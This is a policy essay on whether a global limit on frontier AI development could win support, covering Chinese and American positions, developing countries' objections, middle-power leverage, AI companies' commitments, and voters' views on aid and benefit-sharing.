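Chinese leaders have spoken of shared benefits for several years. In October 2023, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors. *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026), an editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that developed countries monopolise computing power and algorithms while most developing countries are marginalised.

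Xi's latest promises are much smaller than this language suggests. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, or roughly eight a year for each of about 130 countries. He also promised to give 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Neither promise includes money or chips. MAZU may turn out to be worth more than the training, because a good storm warning can save many lives at low cost.

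So far, companies have provided most of the AI benefits that developing countries get from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published strong open-weight models that a university in Nairobi can download and keep. The companies do this for commercial reasons, and the government has not guaranteed that the releases will continue. The government has also proposed export controls on some AI technologies, though the draft rules treat open-source releases leniently.

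A limit would suit China only if it also bound the United States. Such a limit would stop the American lead from growing, and China could ask for the right to buy advanced chips again. But Chinese companies would give up the chance to overtake American ones and would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for equal weight on development and safety, a position consistent with either accepting or rejecting a limit.

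If China stayed out of an agreement, its companies could pass the ceiling within months. They could also supply models, and eventually chips, to any other country that refused to join, which would make refusal more attractive. China showed another form of leverage in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports. It suspended most of the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States.

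### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the two sides agreed "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

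Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In November 2024, both governments had said in writing that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

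These talks concern accidents and weapons, and neither government has publicly offered to limit training. An incident channel could still lead to a broader agreement, because officials who regularly explain accidents to each other learn what the other side can check, and they would need to know that to negotiate one. Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" also does not rule out a deal with one rival, in which no UN agency or group of smaller states would have a vote.

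A deal between only the United States and China could be bad for other countries. The two governments might agree on a worldwide limit on frontier development, use chip controls to enforce it, and promise other countries nothing. They could probably ignore most states at first, since few could become frontier developers soon. But they would need help from countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the UAE, because companies could otherwise move their training there. These hosts are in the best position to ask that a deal include benefits, and other developing countries would have to persuade them to ask for more than their own share.

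### The claim that restriction would keep developing countries behind

Critics of a limit on frontier development often predict that developing countries would see it as a way for the countries leading in AI to stay ahead. Official statements partly support this. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said on 13 September that "the weaponisation of technology and critical minerals can hinder our shared progress" (Hindustan Times, *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session*, 2026). India had objected in similar terms to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal rules, which Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

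In these statements, governments object mainly to export controls, monopolies and rules that bind some countries and exempt others. The statements are good evidence that a limit on followers alone would meet strong resistance, but weaker evidence about a cap that applied to everyone and restrained American companies first. Even that cap could conflict with the right to "develop" AI in the BRICS statement, and it would favour companies that already had large models.

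It also matters who makes the argument, because China and Russia helped write the BRICS texts and both gain when other governments blame Washington for holding them back. South Africa signed both the BRICS texts and the leaders' call, so its government evidently does not see all oversight as an attempt to keep it behind.

Sharing may not answer the objection, and some kinds could strengthen it. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that benefit-sharing schemes are likely to strengthen the United States and China, because governments treat sharing as a form of soft power, much like foreign aid. Developing countries then have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Wiaterek and Snoeij want these countries to set their own terms, but leave the design of such a scheme to further research.

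Opinion surveys offer only indirect evidence of what governments want. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea, so concern does not simply rise with a country's income. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, so many people there may not yet have a settled view.

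A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also from 2025, found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced ones. Across all the countries, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Neither survey asked whether people would accept a cap on training or suspected the motives behind one. Negotiators would learn much more from a survey that asked those questions in India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

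### Support for limits in developing countries

Many developing countries officially accept that frontier AI could be extremely dangerous. In 2023, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of serious and even catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Kenya became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes the following year. Through the leaders' call, Kenya and South Africa have now also asked for verification and capability thresholds.

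Some developing countries have asked for a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for a treaty with bans and regulations. West African states adopted a similar position in Freetown in 2024. That December, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue work on the subject, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But India had opposed a similar resolution a year earlier.

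A country gives up less under a ban on certain AI weapons than under a ceiling on general-purpose models, because hospitals and schools have no use for the weapons. But the campaign for such a ban shows that developing countries do not oppose AI restrictions on principle. They pressed for this ban themselves, and it would restrict the strongest armies most.

Researchers and campaigners in these countries have also argued for limits. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never be allowed to do, and that deadline is about to pass without an agreement. The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, studies the dangers of advanced AI from an African perspective. Its researchers helped write *Why Global South Countries Need to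 Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu and colleagues, 2024), which urges governments in the Global South not to leave the subject to richer states.

Poorer countries have good reasons of their own to want a limit. A ministry with two security specialists will struggle against automated hacking that a large bank can survive. A government that cannot tax foreign AI companies also has little money to support people who lose their jobs. A limit would give both more time to prepare. But these countries need growth more urgently than rich ones, so even a president who believed the warnings about AI could lose an election if voters blamed the delay for unemployment.

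Support may depend on how governments present the offer. Offering aid in exchange for accepting a limit on frontier development resembles the bargains that disappointed developing countries over vaccines and nuclear technology. An offer in which American and Chinese companies stop frontier development first, inspectors come from every region, and the first clinics open before other countries sign would be much harder to describe as a trick.

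### The leverage of middle powers

Middle powers, meaning countries with real influence but no frontier lead, could use their markets and resources to press for a limit on frontier development or for better terms. Not all of them want a limit. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and that France would take part in the frontier race, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model, according to 정's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026).

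A strict limit would forbid Macron's joint model, and releasing it openly would make any limit harder to enforce. Yet his foreign minister told the Security Council that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. France could reconcile the two positions by using the project as leverage, offering to give it up in return for guaranteed access to American models and a role in inspections.

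| Means of pressure | Who could use it | How soon it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a market | India, the European Union | Days to months | Local users lose the service |
| Withholding chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Germany, Japan | A year or more | Existing chips keep running |
| Withholding minerals or uranium | DR Congo, Indonesia, Kazakhstan | Months to years | Stockpiles and harm to other industries |
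| Closing or inspecting data centres | The UAE, Malaysia and other hosts | Days | Companies can build elsewhere |

**Markets.** Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as the largest open market for technology giants and the second-largest for OpenAI. India has many users but brings in little revenue. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a subscription there for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month. Even 50 million subscribers at that price would pay less than $3 billion a year, under 3% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Companies still want those users because they hope to earn more from them later and do not want to lose them to a Chinese rival.

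A group of countries could do more. The 20 countries behind the leaders' call produce roughly a seventh of world output, and with India, Brazil, France, Britain and Japan the share would be about 30%. If all of them refused to buy from companies that broke a limit, developers would lose a large part of their income. The governments could start with their own purchases. Bioni and colleagues suggest that the G7 countries adopt common rules for buying AI, so that governments combine their purchasing power and can switch suppliers more easily. Such rules could require suppliers to comply with a limit, though the United States, a G7 member, would probably object.

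**Chipmaking equipment.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the leaders' call, and together they could stop the supply of new machines to every chipmaker. But factories would keep using the machines they have, so computing power would continue to grow for some time. The shortage would eventually raise the price of inference, and poor countries would be among the first to go without. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in California.

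**Minerals and uranium.** The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later switched to quotas, and the price more than doubled. Most cobalt goes into batteries, however, so an embargo would hurt carmakers long before it hurt AI companies. Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium, which some AI companies want for nuclear-powered data centres, but power stations usually hold enough fuel for a year or more. Minerals are more useful for attracting investment. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies built smelters there. A country with copper or cobalt could similarly ask for chips and training as part of a mining contract. Modi's complaint about weaponised minerals suggests that India would not support an embargo.

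**Data centres.** Gulf states offer cheap energy, land and ample capital. The UAE is building a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, and an Emirati state-backed fund has invested in OpenAI. As a host, the UAE could admit inspectors or cut the power to a forbidden training run within hours, which no mineral exporter could do. But it needs American licences for the chips, so the United States could respond to pressure from the UAE by stopping deliveries. A strict limit on frontier development would also reduce the UAE's revenue from its new campus, unless the agreement let it sell the computing power for inference.

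## What companies, taxpayers and voters would accept

A government that accepted both a limit on frontier development and a sharing scheme would have to defend them at home. A few companies and their investors would lose the most, and they know what is at stake and can pay lobbyists to protect it. The gains would be spread over billions of people, most of whom cannot vote in a frontier state. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why small groups with a lot at stake usually organise better than large groups whose members each have little to gain.

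American AI companies are well organised but divided over regulation. In August 2025, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, which planned to spend more than $100 million on candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules.

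In China, the Communist Party would decide without facing a competitive election, but it still has reason to care about public complaints. Chinese internet users often object that foreign aid wastes money needed by poor people at home. Officials now prefer what they call "small and beautiful" projects, and Xi's offer of training places and a weather-warning system fits that preference.

### When concentrated interests have lost

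Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, although slave owners had many allies in Parliament and enslaved people had no vote. A mass campaign by churches and petitioners made abolition popular. Parliament also paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Compensating those who lose from an AI agreement could also use up money meant for poor countries.

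A more recent case is PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS abroad, for which Congress authorised $15 billion over five years in 2003. Almost none of the patients could vote in the United States, but evangelical Christians and AIDS activists campaigned for them, President George W. Bush made the programme a priority, and drug companies stood to gain a large customer. PEPFAR cost each taxpayer little and threatened no powerful industry, so it is better evidence about sharing AI's benefits than about limiting frontier development.

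The ozone agreement restricted an industry, but some companies in that industry expected to profit from substitutes. Few AI companies could expect to profit from a strict limit on frontier development, unless they sold specialised tools that the limit allowed.

### What each group stands to lose or gain

Leading developers would lose far more from the limit than from sharing. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its first public share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. That is almost 30 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors would mostly be paying for future growth. If a limit cut the valuation by a tenth, they would lose $200 billion. A 1% annual levy on that revenue would take nearly 300 years to cost as much.

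Developers might welcome some kinds of sharing, such as subsidized access to hosted models, which would bring them customers. They would resist giving away model weights, especially if a limit on frontier development left them with no better model to sell. Such a limit might protect the leading company's profits, which could make that company less opposed to the limit.

Chipmakers would lose sales if developers stopped building larger training clusters, and sharing could replace only a small part of those sales. At the October quarter's rate, a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales is about $43 billion a year. To replace that tenth, governments would have to equip almost 700 regional data centres with 2,000 chips each every year. Nvidia would still prefer a scheme that bought chips to one that taxed them.

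Chipmakers and some AI developers have conflicting interests on chip exports. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists chip export controls among the policies that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have supported. These controls shrink Nvidia's market and can stop a foreign university from buying chips, but Anthropic can still sell that university hosted access to its models.

For cloud providers, the effect depends largely on contracts. Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion for computing are future income for its suppliers, who would fight any limit that let developers cancel. Cloud companies could still rent out chips for inference, and donor-funded credits would pay them to do so. They could also donate time on idle chips for little more than the cost of the electricity, which made up only about a tenth of the yearly cost of the regional data centre described earlier.

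Open-weight developers would face a ceiling on new models and perhaps a ban on releasing the best ones. They could gain from a scheme that paid local engineers to adapt their models, or lose users to one that subsidised their closed rivals. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador to the UN urged countries to promote open-source models, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said common standards should support both open and closed developers and not entrench incumbents, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

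A modest levy would hurt investors much less than a limit that removed expected growth. There may soon be many more investors, because once Anthropic sells shares to the public, pension and index funds will probably buy them, giving millions of American savers a small stake in its growth. According to Basu, Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

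Workers at home have more reason to support a limit. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A limit would help protect jobs that existing models cannot do, although electricians and builders would lose work on data centres. It would be harder to persuade the same people to support sharing. If better translation software helps companies move office work abroad, subsidising it would look to them like helping foreign competitors. Unions would probably rather spend an AI levy on retraining their own members.

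### What companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made some of the broadest promises. It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter does not commit a specific sum to other countries or give them a way to enforce its promises.

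In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions and calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". His position conflicts with proposals such as MAGIC, which would give one laboratory a monopoly. He promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction, which he says would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people collectively value most.

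Bids in an auction reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. If a clinic can afford 10 cents for a consultation and a trading firm offers 20 cents for the same computing power, the trading firm gets it. A limit that capped chip production would make this problem worse, because more bidders would compete for each chip. The free version would help many individuals, but Meta would decide how good it was.

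At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that companies should train a model only if they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. According to Stanciuc, he said OpenAI had sometimes slowed down without waiting for its rivals and would do so again. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses, so other countries would need a firmer commitment before giving up anything in return.

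The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *OpenAI's topchef taler i næste uge til FN's Sikkerhedsråd* (2026) reports that, before the UN Security Council meeting, an OpenAI spokesperson said Altman would discuss how to make AI benefit people all over the world. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026) reports that one of the principles he presented was that the gains from scientific progress and economic growth should serve the people. That principle doesn't specify which country's people should benefit, so it could support either a global fund or a tax cut in Ohio.

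Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Council to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. He had published a fuller plan earlier that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
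- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second may be illegal without government help, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei also says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. That should make the plan easier for the US government to accept, but China has little reason to help preserve an American lead.

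Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently in the lead. A leading company has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down. That is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, even if Amodei's fears are sincere and his plan is right.

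An independent monitoring group found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone, so this breaks no commitment, but it shows how little a call for restraint changes while competitors continue.

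Some of the companies' newer work could make a limit easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Figures on computing power would help inspectors tell whether a company had moved chips from research to serving customers.

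In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

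Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight and considers loss a useful but incomplete measure for that purpose. Unlike a cap on training compute, a limit on loss would count gains from better pretraining methods. But loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep improving its models without crossing the limit.

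AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, as Kaplan notes, so inspectors would need the right to see the companies' records. The exchange between the two scientists is a technical step towards a limit, but it doesn't settle how other countries would share in what AI produces.

### The White House accord

The most formal joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They will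 also meet regularly to set standards.

These terms do not limit training or give other countries access, chips or money. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei said it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors could help verify a limit if a law or treaty created one.

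### What voters support

In polls, most Americans favour caution about AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. They found that 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

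The polls are good evidence that voters would tolerate slower progress. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion, but Gallup's partner has the opposite interest and its poll supports the same conclusion. The polls are weak evidence that voters would keep supporting a particular treaty after a year of advertisements against it, because neither question described a ceiling on training compute, foreign inspectors in American data centres or a fall in the value of people's pensions.

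The November 2026 elections give a little more evidence of what voters would accept. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Aguirre's institute titled its statement on the Senate results *The pro-human movement is winning*. According to Transformer's more cautious *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favoured safety rules did well.

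Politicians can probably now support AI regulation with less fear of the industry's money. But the elections did not test support for a global cap, much less for sharing AI's benefits internationally. A cap adopted as a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore Republican votes.

Polls on foreign aid are the closest evidence of whether voters would support sharing AI's benefits. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 American adults which kinds of help the United States should give to people in developing countries. It found that 83% supported giving medicine and medical supplies, 78% food and clothing, and 63% help with economic development. None of these questions mentioned AI. Voters would probably see a free diagnostic tool for clinics as closer to medicine, and a regional data centre as closer to economic development.

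Many voters also overestimate how much their country already spends on foreign aid. In a February 2025 poll of about 1,300 adults by the health-policy organisation KFF, the average guess was 26% of the federal budget, while the real share is about 1%. The share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% after they heard the real figure.

### Shrinking aid budgets

Foreign aid has been cut despite broad sympathy for it. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by about 7% in 2024, to $212 billion, and in mid-2025 the OECD expected a further fall of 9% to 17% that year. That further fall would be $19 billion to $36 billion, or two to nearly four times the $10 billion fund used as an example earlier. The Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development in July 2025. Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027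 to pay for defence.

Sharing AI would be cheap by comparison. If the United States paid a quarter of the $10 billion fund, roughly its share of world output, it would spend about $16 per income-tax return. Providing everyone in extreme poverty with a service like the thousand-clinic scheme would cost around $120 million a year, or 75 cents per return, if costs elsewhere were the same. But politicians risk little by cutting such a programme, because the people who would notice live abroad.

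Health aid has had somewhat better protection. When Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid in July 2025, Republican senators insisted on removing a planned $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the US global HIV programme. Its supporters had spent two decades building ties with churches, doctors and members of both parties. PEPFAR was still harmed when the aid agency that ran many of its projects closed, so even a popular programme needs support beyond a single year's budget.

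### Campaigns for a moratorium

Outside government, much of the pressure for a limit comes from civil society. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicises one such appeal, which covers frontier AI as a whole. Earlier campaigns mostly presented benefits as something safe technology would bring. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause, described a future "AI summer" in which developers would build systems "for the clear benefit of all". It did not propose a way to pay for the systems in countries that could not afford them.

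The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. In September 2026, Aguirre also proposed criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and said that people could still build controllable tools to cure diseases. These proposals cover what developers may build and leave the distribution of the results to others.

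Keeping such demands narrow can help them win support from across the political spectrum. Both Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the 2025 statement. Bannon might not have signed if it had included a clause sending American money abroad. But a campaign for a worldwide moratorium will eventually need the consent of governments such as India's, and it will then have to say what they would receive.

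### Sharing with supporters at home

The Trump administration has chosen the form of sharing it finds easiest to defend, which in practice is mostly exports. When science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected a pause at the Security Council, he also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them "to share in the benefits of this technology", AsiaOne reports. At India's AI summit in February, the administration promoted American technology as a route to national "sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It also announced financing, common standards and a Tech Corps to help countries adopt American AI (Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026)).

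A second programme, Pax Silica, brings together countries that are home to advanced technology companies. US officials justify it by the need for reliable supply chains and economic security, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Under that reasoning, a country with no minerals or chip factories to offer in return has little claim, however poor its people are.

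| Form of sharing | Likely supporters in the United States | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised hosted models and cloud credits | Developers, cloud companies, trade officials | Rivals left out of the scheme |
| Chips for foreign owners | Chipmakers | Security officials and some developers |
| Cyber defence and safety testing | Security agencies, banks, software companies | Officials worried about leaks |
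| Health programmes | Churches, doctors, suppliers | Politicians who want to cut aid |
| Cash from a levy on AI companies | Anti-poverty groups | Developers, investors, voters who want the money spent at home |

Security aid is easy to defend because repairs to widely used software also protect Americans. Training foreign inspectors has a similar appeal, since they could help check that other countries keep to the limit.

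Health programmes can also win support from companies that profit from them. In November 2025, the State Department agreed to pay the American company Zipline up to $150 million to expand drone deliveries of medical supplies in Africa, and the African governments involved would pay to use the service. An AI scheme for clinics could follow this pattern, with American money paying for the connections and first installation, and local budgets covering some of the running costs.

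Cash has the weakest support, though recipients may value it most. The forms of sharing popular in Washington keep much of the money with American companies and leave the recipient dependent on them. A developing country could accept an export subsidy as a start and still ask for terms that outlast the next election, such as several years' funding paid in advance and the freedom to switch suppliers. American companies might help it get the advance funding, because they would receive the payments.
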